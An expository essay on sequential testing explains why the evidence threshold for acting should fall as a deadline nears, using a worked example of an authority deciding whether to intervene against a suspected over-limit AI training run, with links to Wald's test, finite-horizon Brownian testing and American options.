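# Evidence thresholds that fall as a deadline approaches: sequential testing and suspected AI training runs

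## Evidence, error costs and the choice between acting and waiting

Sequential testing is the branch of statistics that deals with choosing, after each new piece of evidence, whether to act or wait for more. Here, an authority suspects that a data centre is running an AI training run above an agreed compute limit. Each week it receives one ambiguous signal that makes this somewhat more or less likely. Intervening against an innocent data centre would be a serious mistake, so the authority has good reason to wait, but it can't stop a run that has already finished. The strength of evidence it should require before acting usually falls as the finish approaches, because there is less left to learn by waiting. An older theory, in which the required strength stays constant, helps explain why.

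A training run is the long computation in which a developer adjusts a model's internal parameters to fit data. Engineers measure its size in FLOP, the number of elementary arithmetic operations it takes. A compute limit prohibits runs above a set number of FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would set the limit at 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the 3 × 10^24 used to train the model DeepSeek-V3. According to the draft's notes, 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week. At that rate, 160 of them would need ten weeks to reach the limit.

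The authority in this case is hypothetical, because no binding international limit of this kind appears to exist as of late November 2026. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) surveys eight schemes for international AI agreements, all of them proposals. The nearest official step was the US and China's agreement in September to hold a dialogue, reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026), mention exchanging "views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). None of this caps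 anybody's training, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes President Trump as opposed to "any form of globalist regulation". Several governments signed a legally binding Council of Europe treaty on AI in 2024, but it sets out principles such as privacy and transparency and exempts national security, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*.

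The ambiguity of its evidence is fairly realistic. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres larger than 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. The 160-chip cluster described above is about sixty times smaller. An authority looking for such a cluster would have to combine evidence from sources such as power readings, chip sales records and informants, each of which can mislead.

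### Updating on one signal

Before a signal arrives, the authority holds some probability that the run exists, the prior. Afterwards it holds a revised one, the posterior. The revision is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that the run exists divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

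The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the signal is if the run exists than if it does not. Suppose the weekly signal is positive with probability 0.7 if there is a run and 0.3 if there is none. A positive signal then has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, and a negative signal has a ratio of 3/7.

If the prior probability is 10 percent and the first signal is positive, the odds rise from 1/9 to 1/9 × 7/3 = 7/27, which is a probability of 7/34, or 20.6 percent. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 suspicions, 100 are true and produce 70 positive signals, while 900 are false and produce 270, so 70 of the 340 positives come from real runs. This is lower than people often expect from a signal that is right 70 percent of the time, because at this prior false suspicions outnumber true ones nine to one.

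A negative first signal would have lowered the probability to 4.5 percent. A positive and a negative signal cancel exactly, in either order, so the authority only has to track the number of positives minus the number of negatives.

Multiplying the weekly likelihood ratios is valid only if the signals are independent, given whether the suspected training run is real. Two reports from one informant with a grudge should not each count as a factor of 7/3, because the grudge could explain both.

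### The static threshold

A probability of 20.6 percent does not by itself tell anyone what to do. That depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let F be the loss from intervening when there is no prohibited run, and M the loss from a prohibited run that finishes, all of which the authority averts if it stops the run in time. If the probability of a run is p, acting now has an expected loss of (1 − p)F, and never acting has an expected loss of pM. The two are equal when

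p = F/(F + M)

This is the static threshold, and it depends only on the ratio of the losses. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. If a finished run is 99 times worse than a false alarm, the threshold is 1 percent. The formula is standard in statistics. The textbook chapter *Applications. Markov Models* derives it for an observer who must accept one of two hypotheses and incurs a fixed loss for accepting the wrong one.

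Take F = 1 and M = 4, so that a missed run is four times as bad as a false alarm and the static threshold is 20 percent. An authority that starts at 10 percent then faces these figures:

| Positive signals minus negative | Probability of a run | Expected loss, act now | Expected loss, never act |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.0% | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| −1 | 4.5% | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 10.0% | 0.90 | 0.40 |
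| +1 | 20.6% | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| +2 | 37.7% | 0.62 | 1.51 |
| +3 | 58.5% | 0.41 | 2.34 |
| +4 | 76.7% | 0.23 | 3.07 |

A single positive signal just barely tips the comparison toward intervening. If the authority had to decide now, with no chance to revisit the choice, it should intervene at a probability of 20.6 percent, even though it would be wrong about four times in five. That sounds reckless partly because the comparison leaves out a third option, waiting a week and looking again.

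### Wald's test and its constant thresholds

Abraham Wald added the option of waiting in the mid-1940s with his sequential probability ratio test. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) give its standard form in *Beyond boundaries*, a survey of the field. The observer multiplies the likelihood ratios together as evidence comes in, and stops to accept one hypothesis if the product reaches an upper limit or the other if it reaches a lower limit. While the product is between the limits, the observer takes another observation.

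With the weekly signal above, the product reaches a limit when positives or negatives are far enough ahead. Suppose the authority concludes that the run exists once positives are three ahead, and that it does not once negatives are three ahead. The upper limit is then (7/3)³, about 12.7. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, works through examples of this type, in which every observation multiplies the product by some number t or by 1/t. With t = 7/3, the notes' formulas give an error rate of 7.3 percent in each direction and an average length of 6.4 weeks. An authority that fixed the number of weeks in advance and went with the majority of the signals would need 13 weeks to get an error rate that low, because it could not stop early in clear cases.

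An observer can also calculate the limits from tolerable error rates. *Testing Optimality of Sequential Decision-Making* (Dörpinghaus, Neri and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual approximation for the upper limit, which is one minus the rate of missed runs, divided by the rate of false alarms. Here that is 0.927/0.073, or 12.7 again. The match is exact because the lead moves one step at a time and cannot jump past the limit. Most real evidence moves the lead in jumps, which makes the formula only approximate.

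Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true, among all tests with error rates at least as low. The MIT notes call the result "unexpectedly strong", since one might expect that waiting longer in guilty cases could shorten the wait in innocent ones. *A Simple Geometric Proof* (2025) gives a newer argument for the case of symmetric yes-or-no signals, the kind used here.

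The theorem takes the error rates as given. An authority that knows F and M would rather derive its limits from them, but to do so it must also know how much loss each observation adds. Suppose the probability is 20 percent, where acting and never acting both have an expected loss of 0.8. One more signal has a 38 percent chance of being positive, which would raise the probability to 36.8 percent and make acting the better choice. It has a 62 percent chance of being negative, which would lower the probability to 9.7 percent and make leaving the site alone the better choice. Averaged over both outcomes, the expected loss falls to 0.48. The signal is therefore worth getting if doing so adds a loss of less than 0.32, nearly a third of the loss from a false alarm.

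At 50 percent, the same signal has no value on its own, because the authority would intervene whether the signal raised the probability to 70 percent or lowered it to 30 percent. Only a string of negatives could change the decision, and each signal in the string adds a cost. As the probability climbs, the required string gets longer and less likely, until its expected benefit no longer justifies its cost. If each signal costs 0.05, an authority that starts at 10 percent does best to act when its probability reaches 76.7 percent and to drop the suspicion when it falls to 4.5 percent. Because the probability moves in jumps, the exact limits lie slightly inside those two figures. The continuation region, where it is best to keep watching, lies between the limits.

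*Applications. Markov Models* shows that the static threshold never falls outside the two limits. At the static threshold, the observer is least sure which choice is better, so information is most useful. The upper limit can be much higher than the static threshold, for example 76.7 percent compared with 20 percent. An authority that can wait should therefore demand much more evidence before acting than the static formula suggests, even though it still weighs the two mistakes the same way.

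These limits stay the same from week to week because an authority at 30 percent in week 2 and one at 30 percent in week 200 face identical futures. The next signal costs both of them the same and is equally likely to come up positive. The penalties are also the same, and both can go on buying signals for as long as they like. The second has spent far more on watching, but it can't recover that money whatever it does next, so the best choice for one is also the best choice for the other. *Applications. Markov Models* calls this an invariance in time. *Notes on the Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Skibinsky, 1963) makes it a separate step in the proof: the gain from continuing depends on the date and the past data only through the relative likelihoods of the two hypotheses.

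The argument for a constant threshold holds only if the cost per observation is constant, there is no last date, and the observations are independent and identically distributed. A deadline violates the second condition, so the threshold no longer stays constant. The third condition means that, given whether a training run is under way, each week's signal has the same probabilities as every other week's and does not depend on earlier ones.

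This last assumption is the one most likely to fail in practice, but the effect may be small. *A Linear Programming Approach to Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2015) computes the best test for a process in which each observation depends partly on the one before. That test's limits shift with the latest observation, and it takes 7.45 observations on average. The best test with constant limits takes 7.73, less than 4 percent more. This is a single example with one kind of dependence, but Bartroff and Tartakovsky cite a more general result by Lai (1981), that under certain conditions Wald's test is nearly optimal for dependent evidence when the tolerated error rates are very small.

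### Tests that end only in action

Wald's test is two-sided, meaning it can end in either verdict. A one-sided test has a single limit, so the observer's only early decision is to act, and until then they keep watching.

For decades, statisticians have studied tests that can run forever. Lorden (1973), in *Open-Ended Tests for Koopman-Darmois Families*, caps the probability of ever stopping when the suspicion is false, then looks for tests that stop quickly when it is true. Burdick (1973), in *A Best Sequential Test for Symmetry*, studies tests that have a positive chance of never ending if the suspicion is false. With the weekly signal used here, an authority that acts only when positives outnumber negatives by three, and otherwise keeps watching, has a 7.9 percent chance of ever acting against an innocent site. In the other 92 percent of innocent cases, it never reaches a verdict.

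The one-sided version fits the suspected training run better. An authority gains little from formally declaring a site innocent while it can still monitor it, and a quiet month does not oblige it to stop looking. But if monitoring also takes few resources, the cost per observation, which kept Wald's upper limit below certainty, becomes negligible. If signals were free and the run never finished, the authority would have no reason to act without proof. Waiting is harmful in this case because the run can finish before the authority acts.

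### The example in full

The example uses invented numbers. It keeps F = 1 and M = 4, so the static threshold is still 20 percent, and the weekly signal still multiplies the odds by 7/3 or 3/7. The authority monitors for free and uses a one-sided test. It can decide on six dates, weeks 0 to 5, and one new signal arrives between consecutive dates, so five signals are still to come at week 0 and none at week 5. If a run exists, it finishes just after week 5. An intervention on any of the six dates takes effect at once and averts all of M.

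Real cases are more complicated than this in nearly every respect. For example, an outsider can only estimate the finish date. But Wald's approach runs into difficulty even in this simplified case, because his test with a lead of three takes 6.4 weeks on average to reach a decision and the authority has only five.

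## Why a known deadline lowers the threshold

With only five signals to come, the authority can work out its best policy exactly by backward induction, which means starting from the last week and working back. In week 5 it has no more signals to wait for, so it faces the same one-off choice as in the static case and should act at 20 percent or above and otherwise leave the site alone. Once it knows this, it can work out whether to act in week 4 or wait for the last signal. It can then use the week 4 answer to work out what to do in week 3, and so on back to week 0.

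The calculation has to run backwards because a signal's value depends on the decisions it might change. In week 2, the authority can't tell what another week of evidence is worth until it knows what it would do with that evidence in week 3.

### Working back from week 5

The arithmetic is simplest in odds. Suppose the odds of a run are x, so that among many similar suspicions there are x real runs for every innocent site. Now count the losses per innocent site. Acting loses 1, for one false alarm. Never acting loses 4x, because each of the x real runs finishes and does 4 units of damage. In week 5 the authority takes the smaller of the two:

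W₅(x) = min(1, 4x)

In any earlier week it can act or wait:

W(x) = min(1, 0.3 · Wnext(7x/3) + 0.7 · Wnext(3x/7))

The 1 is again the loss from acting now. The rest is the loss from waiting, where Wnext is W for the following week. Three in ten innocent sites give a misleading positive signal, which raises the odds to 7x/3. The other seven give a negative signal, which lowers the odds to 3x/7. The formula has no separate terms for real runs because Wnext already includes the losses from the real runs that go with each innocent site. It also has no term for never acting, since an authority that keeps waiting and does nothing in week 5 has never acted. Multiplying W by the probability that the site is innocent converts it back to an ordinary expected loss.

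An authority at 30 percent in week 4, or odds of 3/7, should wait. If it waits and the signal is positive, its probability rises to 50 percent and it acts, for a loss of 1 per innocent site. If the signal is negative, its probability falls to 15.5 percent and it leaves the site alone, for a loss of 4 × 9/49, or 0.73. Weighted by the chance of each signal at an innocent site, the average loss is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.73 = 0.81, which is less than the loss of 1 from acting immediately. In ordinary expected losses, that is 0.57 for waiting and 0.70 for acting.

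The loss after a negative signal rises with the starting probability, reaching 1 when the signal would leave the odds at exactly 1/4, the static threshold. The threshold odds in week 4 are therefore 7/3 × 1/4 = 7/12, a probability of 36.8 percent. Above that, the authority would act in week 5 whatever the last signal was, so the signal is useless to it.

The same step works for week 3. Waiting is useless there only if a negative signal would still leave the odds at or above the threshold for week 4. Each step back multiplies the threshold odds by another 7/3, so with k signals to come:

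threshold odds = 0.25 × (7/3)^k

| Week | Signals to come | Threshold | Lead of positives needed, starting from 10% | Threshold if each week of waiting costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 94.5% | 6 | 85.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 88.1% | 5 | 82.2% |
| 2 | 3 | 76.1% | 4 | 72.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 57.6% | 3 | 55.9% |
| 4 | 1 | 36.8% | 2 | 36.3% |
| 5 | 0 | 20.0% | 1 | 20.0% |

An authority that starts at 10 percent can't reach its threshold before week 3, because its lead can't exceed the number of signals it has received. It reaches the threshold in week 3 only if all three signals are positive, which happens about 6 percent of the time.

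Each date has a single cut-off because a higher probability today means a higher probability tomorrow, whichever signal arrives. If no signal could change the decision at 60 percent, none could at 70. *Optimal stopping*, a set of online notes, gives the general conditions for a single cut-off. The gain from delaying by one step must move in only one direction as the evidence strengthens, and strong evidence today must make strong evidence tomorrow more likely.

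### What the early thresholds mean

Suppose the signals alternate, starting with a positive. The authority's probability is then 20.6 percent in weeks 1, 3 and 5. It should wait in weeks 1 and 3 but act in week 5, even though its evidence is no stronger than in week 1, because its alternatives have changed. In week 1, acting has an expected loss of 0.79, while waiting for the other four signals and then deciding has an expected loss of 0.35. In week 5, the only alternative to acting is to let any run finish, with an expected loss of 0.82.

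The early thresholds are high because acting early is harmless only if the authority would still act after negative signals in every remaining week. After three positives in three weeks, the authority's estimate is 58.5 percent. Two negatives would lower it to 20.6 percent, which is still high enough to act on in week 5, so the authority loses nothing by acting at once. After two positives in two weeks, the estimate is 37.7 percent, and three negatives would lower it to 4.5 percent, which is too low to act on. If the authority had already intervened, it would have given up the chance to discover its mistake.

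At and above the thresholds in the table's third column, acting and waiting have the same expected loss, so an authority that ignored those thresholds and always waited until week 5 would do just as well. Starting from 10 percent, its expected loss would be 0.21, compared with 0.40 if it had to make a final decision in week 0. Waiting does as well as acting because the example assumes that watching is free, the finish date is certain, and an intervention in week 5 works as well as one in week 0.

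Above the threshold, even a small loss from waiting breaks the tie and makes acting strictly better. Suppose each week of waiting adds a loss of 0.01 for the analysts' time, a hundredth of the loss from a false alarm. The thresholds then fall to the values in the last column, with the largest drops in the early weeks. At 90 percent in week 0, only five negatives in a row could change the decision, and the chance of that is about 2 percent. An authority that loses nothing by waiting may as well wait for them, but that chance is too small to justify the weekly loss.

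The loss from waiting also limits the threshold when the deadline is far away. If waiting causes no loss, the threshold rises towards certainty as the number of remaining signals grows. With a loss of 0.01 per week, it can never pass 99 percent, because at that point the expected loss from acting is only 0.01, no more than the loss from waiting another week.

The more the remaining signals could reveal, the more reason an authority has to hold back early on, and the more steeply its threshold then falls. If each signal were right 60 percent of the time instead of 70, the threshold with free waiting would start at 65.5 percent in week 0 and fall to 27.3 percent by week 4. If each were right 90 percent of the time, it would start at 99.99 percent and still be at 69.2 percent in week 4. The static threshold is 20 percent in both cases. If inspectors were due to visit between weeks 4 and 5 and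 were certain to find any run that existed, the authority should demand proof through week 4, because the visit could still clear any site not already proved guilty.

### Why less time means a lower threshold

The numbers above are invented, but there is a more general reason for the direction of the change. An authority with three weeks left can do at least as well as one with two weeks left and the same probability. If waiting causes no loss, it can ignore the first week's signal and then follow the best two-week plan. If waiting causes a loss, but the loss and the quality of the signals are the same every week, it can follow the two-week plan now and make its final decision a week before the deadline.

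The expected loss from acting now, by contrast, depends only on the probability, not on the date. As the deadline approaches, the best plan for waiting gets worse or stays the same, so the option value of waiting shrinks and the continuation region narrows. In the example, at a probability of 50 percent and with no loss from waiting itself, the option value is 0.203 in week 0, 0.158 in week 1, 0.118 in week 2, 0.065 in week 3, and zero in weeks 4 and 5.

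*Optimal Stopping*, another set of notes, makes the same argument about a seller who receives a series of offers. The seller would rather have a given offer early than late, because an early offer leaves more time to receive a better one. So any offer worth accepting early is also worth accepting later.

The argument shows only that the threshold can't rise. In the version of the selling problem where earlier offers stay open, the seller uses the same threshold on every date before the last. The best offer in hand can never get worse, so a seller who has nothing to gain from seeing one more offer has nothing to gain from seeing ten, and needs to look only one step ahead. The authority's position differs because its probability can fall as well as rise, and several signals together can be worth having even if one alone is not. At 50 percent, a single signal is worth nothing, but two are worth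 0.065 because the authority would leave the site alone after two negatives.

The argument can fail if waiting causes losses and conditions also change from week to week. Suppose the next few weeks would bring large losses and almost no information, but a revealing signal will follow. At the start of those weeks, an authority may decide that the signal isn't worth the wait and act at a fairly low probability. At the end of them, the signal is about to arrive, so an authority should require a higher probability before acting. The threshold therefore rises as the deadline approaches, at least until the signal has arrived.

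Campbell and Engelund (2026), in *When should one stop the most exciting game?*, analyse a broad class of such problems. They measure the benefit of continuing to watch in the same way, as the gap between the loss from stopping immediately and the loss under the best plan. They let the rate at which waiting adds to the loss and the speed at which information arrives vary over time, and find that the continuation region can shrink, grow or do both in turn. In one of their examples, the boundary oscillates without settling on a limit as the final date approaches. A falling threshold is therefore the normal result under steady conditions, and an authority that knew its evidence was about to improve sharply would have to redo the calculation.

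### The floor at the static threshold

The threshold falls to the static threshold of 20 percent and no lower. Below 20 percent, never acting is better than acting now. Waiting keeps open the option of never acting, so the best plan that begins with waiting is at least as good as never acting, and therefore better than acting now.

Suppose that in week 5, the last chance to act, an official says that time is running out and the authority must act on what it has. If the probability is 25 percent, the official is right, because acting has an expected loss of 0.75 and letting any run finish has an expected loss of 1. At 15 percent the official is wrong, because acting has an expected loss of 0.85 and holding back has an expected loss of 0.60. Before week 5, the authority could justify holding back even at 25 percent because it might soon learn more. The deadline removes that reason for waiting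 but doesn't add a reason to act, so the authority should still hold back at 15 percent.

The official might reply that 15 percent is enough because a finished run would be so dangerous. That may be true, but it is a claim about M, the damage. If M were 8 instead of 4, the static threshold would be 11.1 percent, and acting at 15 percent would be right. It would also have been right in week 0 if the authority had been forced to make its final decision then. The size of the harm sets the floor, and the time remaining determines how far above it the threshold stands. Lowering the floor because the harm is severe, and then again because the deadline is close, counts the same harm twice.

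### Evidence that arrives continuously

Mathematicians have studied the deadline problem mostly in continuous time. Campbell and Zhang (2024), in *A Mean Field Game of Sequential Testing*, give the standard set-up. The observer watches a quantity that follows

X(t) = αθt + noise

where θ is 1 if the suspicion is true and 0 if it is false. The quantity could be a running total of small excesses in a site's power use. If there is a run, the total drifts upwards at rate α. If there isn't, it wanders without drift. The noise is Brownian motion, also known as a Wiener process, which is the continuous version of a random walk. The observer pays c per unit of time and suffers one loss for a false alarm and another for a miss, called F and M here.

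Because watching itself counts as a loss, this test has an upper and a lower boundary, like Wald's. At the deadline, the observer has no time left to learn anything and must choose, so the boundaries meet at the static threshold, which is 50 percent if the two mistakes are equally bad.

This version needs a penalty for watching because Brownian noise has some chance of reversing any lead over any period, however short. Without a penalty, an observer would have a reason to wait until the deadline at every probability short of certainty. In the example, a weekly signal can reduce the odds to no less than 3/7 of their previous value, so a large enough lead is safe. The example's thresholds can therefore decline smoothly without a penalty, but this depends on its simple yes-or-no signals. With most other kinds of evidence, a gradual decline requires some penalty for waiting.

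Gapeev and Peskir (2004), in *The Wiener sequential testing problem with finite horizon*, solved the problem for a single known drift. They showed that the continuation region lies between two continuous curved boundaries, which are the only solution to a pair of linked integral equations. The curves have no simple formula because the best choice now depends on the date as well as the probability.

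Ekström and Vaicenavicius (2018), in *Bayesian Sequential Testing of the Drift of a Brownian Motion*, extended the result to an unknown drift with almost any prior distribution. The observer in their version has to decide whether the drift is negative, and each kind of mistake has a loss of 1. Let b(t) be the upper boundary at time t, T the deadline and p(T) the probability at the deadline. Their equation for the upper boundary then amounts to this:

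1 − b(t) = expected value of min(p(T), 1 − p(T)) + c × expected time between the boundaries

The left side is the chance of being wrong if the observer decides now, with the probability exactly on the upper boundary. The right side covers the case where the observer keeps collecting evidence until the deadline, T. Its first term is the chance of being wrong when deciding at T. Its second term is the penalty for watching, counted only while the probability is between the two boundaries, because outside them the observer would already have decided. The two sides are equal because deciding and continuing to watch are equally good on the boundary. The lower boundary satisfies a matching equation.

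The right side of each equation depends on the boundaries only at dates later than t. A computer can therefore start at the deadline, where both boundaries are at 50 percent, and work backward. This is the same backward induction as before, but in small time steps instead of weeks.

Ekström and Vaicenavicius also proved that the boundaries move steadily towards each other as time passes. A later deadline moves them apart, and as the deadline is pushed back indefinitely, they approach the boundaries for the same problem with no deadline. When the drift can take only two values, the no-deadline boundaries are constant, as in Wald's test, so the threshold is effectively constant if the deadline is too far off to matter.

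The boundaries can also narrow for a second reason. Ekström and Vaicenavicius show that, with every prior that allows more than two drifts, new evidence moves any given probability less as time goes on, so the observer learns more slowly. *Bayesian sequential composite hypothesis testing in discrete time* (2021) gives a corresponding condition for evidence that comes in separate steps. Starting from the same probability, an earlier observation must spread out the possible next probabilities at least as widely as a later one. In the example used here, the authority knows exactly how a real run and an innocent site would behave, and every signal is equally informative, so the deadline alone causes the fall from 94.5 to 20 percent.

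### The likeness to an option near expiry

Finance has a close parallel in the American put option, which lets its holder sell a share at a fixed price, the strike price, on any date up to expiry. If the strike price is 100 and the share trades at 80, the holder can exercise the option now and gain 20, or keep it in case the share falls further. Keeping it also protects the holder if the share recovers to 110, because the holder can then let the option lapse. Exercising early gives up that protection but brings in the money sooner, so it can earn interest.

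With a year to go, the share has plenty of time to recover, so the holder should exercise only if the price has fallen a long way. A much smaller fall is enough with a day to go, because a large move is unlikely in the time left. For a share that pays no dividends, the price at which exercise becomes worthwhile rises to the strike price as expiry approaches. The strike price has the same role as the static threshold, since the holder should never exercise above it, for example by selling at 100 a share that the market would buy for 110.

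Option pricing and sequential testing also share their mathematics. Cox, in *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, shows that pricing an American put is equivalent to solving an optimal stopping problem, which means choosing when to end a random process. According to the encyclopedia entry *Stochastic Optimal Stopping*, such problems originated in Wald's work on sequential tests. Christensen and Fischer (2023), in *A new integral equation for Brownian stopping problems with finite time horizon*, treat options and sequential statistics in a single framework, in which the continuation region shrinks as the end approaches. They trace the standard boundary equation to van Moerbeke in 1976 and report that Kim and Myneni derived it for American options in the early 1990s. Peskir proved in 2005 that the equation uniquely determines the boundary of the American put, a year after he and Gapeev solved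 the testing problem.

The same equation splits the price of an American option into the value of a similar option that the holder can exercise only at expiry and the early-exercise premium, which is the value of being allowed to exercise sooner. If the interest rate is zero, the premium on a put is also zero, because the holder gains nothing by getting the money early. The authority in the example is in the same position when it loses nothing by waiting, which is why acting early could tie with waiting but never beat it. A weekly loss from waiting makes the right to act early valuable to the authority, as interest does for the option holder.

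In one of Christensen and Fischer's examples, the boundary's distance from its final position just before the end is about 0.64 times the square root of the time left. That distance halves only after three quarters of the remaining time has passed, so most of the movement comes late. Their result assumes smoother payoffs than the authority's, so the 0.64 doesn't apply to a test of this kind. But the weekly example shows a similar pattern, with about three quarters of the fall in its threshold coming in the last three of the five weeks.

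A share's value changes, whereas the suspected run either exists or doesn't, and only the authority's information changes. This has little effect on the calculation, because the decision-maker can't predict the direction of the next change in either case. The more important difference is that an option's expiry date is written in the contract, while an authority watching a data centre would have to estimate its deadline.

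## When the finish date is uncertain

The authority in the example knows that any real run will finish just after week 5. In practice it would have a rougher estimate, such as "probably in four or five weeks, but possibly next week". To use such an estimate, the authority has to convert it into a hazard for each week, which is the probability that a real run finishes during that week, given that it has not already finished.

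The hazard can rise even if the run is equally likely to finish in any week. Suppose it will finish within the next five weeks, with each week equally likely. The hazard in the first week is 20 percent. If the run is still going after that, only four weeks remain, so the next hazard is 25 percent, and the ones after it are 33, 50 and 100 percent. Waiting was safe in the earlier calculation because the finish date was certain, which made the hazard zero in every week until the last. When the hazard is above zero, the authority could lose its chance to act in any week it waits.

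### Deadlines that arrive at random

Thresholds still fall under fairly broad conditions, as Frazier and Yu showed in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines* (2007). Their observer, modelled on people in perception experiments, must choose between two hypotheses before a deadline. The observer knows how likely the deadline is to fall on each date, but not when it will come, and its arrival ends the test at once. The loss has three parts:

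loss = 1 for a wrong answer + c × time taken + d for missing the deadline

A wrong answer sets the unit, so d = 2 means that running out of time is twice as bad as answering wrongly.

The proof begins with the expected loss from continuing, as a function of the probability p that the first hypothesis is true. Any fixed plan for responding to future signals has one expected loss if the hypothesis is true and another if it is false. Its overall expected loss is the average of the two, weighted by p and 1 − p, which is a straight line in p. The best plan at each p is the one whose line is lowest there, and the lower edge of a set of straight lines can only curve like an arch. The expected loss from answering at once is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which forms a tent with its peak at 50 percent. At 0 and 100 percent the arch lies above the tent, because an observer who already knows the answer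 only loses by waiting. So the arch either stays above the tent or drops below it over one unbroken range, the continuation region.

Frazier and Yu then compare two deadlines, the less urgent of which is never more likely than the other to arrive in the next period. The observer's expected loss is the same or lower under the less urgent deadline, even if the observer keeps the plan that was best for the more urgent one.

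Finally, they compare observers who hold the same probability at different dates, such as weeks 3 and 4. Both expect the same kind of signals, but the week 3 observer's deadline is a week further off. If the hazard never falls, that deadline is also less urgent, so continuing is at least as attractive in week 3 as in week 4, while answering at once is equally good in both. The continuation region for week 4 therefore lies inside week 3's, and the two thresholds can only move closer together.

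The argument holds only if d is at least 1/2. An observer at 50 percent who answers at once has an expected loss of 0.5. If the loss from missing the deadline were only 0.3, that observer would rather run out of time than guess. As the hazard rose, the expected wait for the deadline would get shorter and add less to the loss, so the continuation region could widen over time. The authority doesn't have this problem, because missing the deadline has the same result for it as never acting. Never acting was always one of its choices, so missing the deadline can't be better than the best decision available.

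The other condition is that the hazard never falls. Frazier and Yu note that this holds for any distribution with a log-concave density, which is one whose logarithm never curves upwards. Uniform, normal and most other single-peaked distributions have log-concave densities. A distribution of finish dates with two separate peaks does not, and it can make the threshold rise sharply.

In Frazier and Yu's simulations, each signal is positive with probability 0.55 under one hypothesis and 0.45 under the other, so it is much weaker evidence than the 70–30 signal used here. The penalty is c = 0.001 for each signal and d = 2 for missing the deadline, which arrives after 40 signals on average. If the deadline always arrives after exactly 40 signals, the thresholds converge smoothly to 50 percent. If it varies around the same average, the thresholds start to converge earlier, because the deadline might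 come earlier. Greater uncertainty about the date is therefore a reason to act on weaker evidence early on, even if the expected date hasn't changed.

Raising the penalty d also makes the observer answer earlier, but the shift grows only with the logarithm of d, so going from 2 to 1,000 moves the thresholds much less than 500-fold. The probability of a very early deadline falls almost exponentially with its distance from the average date, so answering a little earlier offsets a much larger penalty.

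The paper's discussion and plots are inconsistent about the effect of c, the cost of time. According to the discussion, a larger c makes the observer more conservative, with thresholds further from 50 percent. In the plots, which use c = 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004, the thresholds move closer to 50 percent as c rises. The plots are right, because raising the cost of signals can't give the observer a reason to collect more of them.

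### A hazard that stays the same

If the hazard is the same every week, an observer who has already waited ten weeks can expect the same remaining time as one who has just started, so the thresholds stay level, as in Wald's test. Dayanik and Yu (2013) prove this for any number of competing hypotheses in *Reward-Rate Maximization in Sequential Identification under a Stochastic Deadline*.

A constant hazard has the same effect as discounting, which means giving less weight to later benefits. If the opportunity to act has a 5 percent probability of disappearing each week, it survives t weeks with probability 0.95^t. A benefit t weeks away is then worth 0.95^t as much as the same benefit today, just as it would be for an impatient decision-maker with no deadline. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) uses this equivalence in a proof.

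Level thresholds conflict with another claim in Frazier and Yu's paper. They state that if the deadline is certain to arrive eventually, the two thresholds must meet at some point, after which the observer always answers at once. Their proof assumes that the hazard rises towards 100 percent, but a deadline can be certain to arrive even if the hazard stays constant. With a constant hazard of 1 percent per week, c = 0.001, d = 2 and the 70–30 signal, an observer at 50 percent has an expected loss of 0.5 from answering now, and about 0.32 from taking one more signal and then answering. These expected losses are the same every week, so the thresholds never meet, even though the deadline is sure to arrive.

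A constant hazard describes the situation of an authority that has no idea how far along a run is and learns nothing about its progress. It might feel growing pressure to act as the months go by, but the passage of time alone doesn't justify accepting weaker evidence that a run is under way.

Dayanik and Yu also allow for a delay between making a decision and the decision taking effect, during which the deadline may arrive. Suppose an intervention takes two weeks and the hazard is 10 percent in each week. Only 81 percent of real runs would still be unfinished when the intervention took effect, so it would avert an average loss of 0.81 × 4 = 3.24 per run instead of 4. The static threshold would rise from 20 percent to 1/(1 + 3.24), or 23.6 percent. A last-chance decision therefore requires somewhat stronger evidence when the intervention is slow, because acting achieves less.

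### A deadline that exists only if the suspicion is true

In Frazier and Yu's problem, the deadline arrives whichever hypothesis is true, but an innocent data centre has no prohibited training run and therefore no finish date.

Ekström and Wang (2022), in *Stopping problems with an unknown state*, developed a theory for such cases, which they describe as largely unstudied. One of their examples is a company deciding whether to hire a candidate who may be good or bad. The company learns more from each test, but the candidate may accept another offer first. Good candidates are more likely to get other offers, so waiting mainly risks losing them. The authority's case is more extreme because a real run can finish before the authority acts, while an innocent site remains open to mistaken intervention indefinitely.

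The earlier recursion needs only a small change. Let x be the number of unfinished real runs per innocent site, and h the hazard for the coming week. Then

W(x) = min(1, 4hx + 0.3 · Wnext(7(1 − h)x/3) + 0.7 · Wnext(3(1 − h)x/7))

If the authority waits, a fraction h of the x runs finish during the week and do 4 units of damage each, which gives the term 4hx. The next signal multiplies the odds of the remaining (1 − h)x runs by 7/3 or 3/7, as before.

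Suppose the hazards for the five weeks are 5, 5, 10, 20 and 35 percent, and any run still going at the end of week 5 finishes just after it. The run could finish at any time, but it is more likely to finish in the later weeks. These numbers are invented, and a real authority would have to estimate them from evidence about the hardware and the size of the run.

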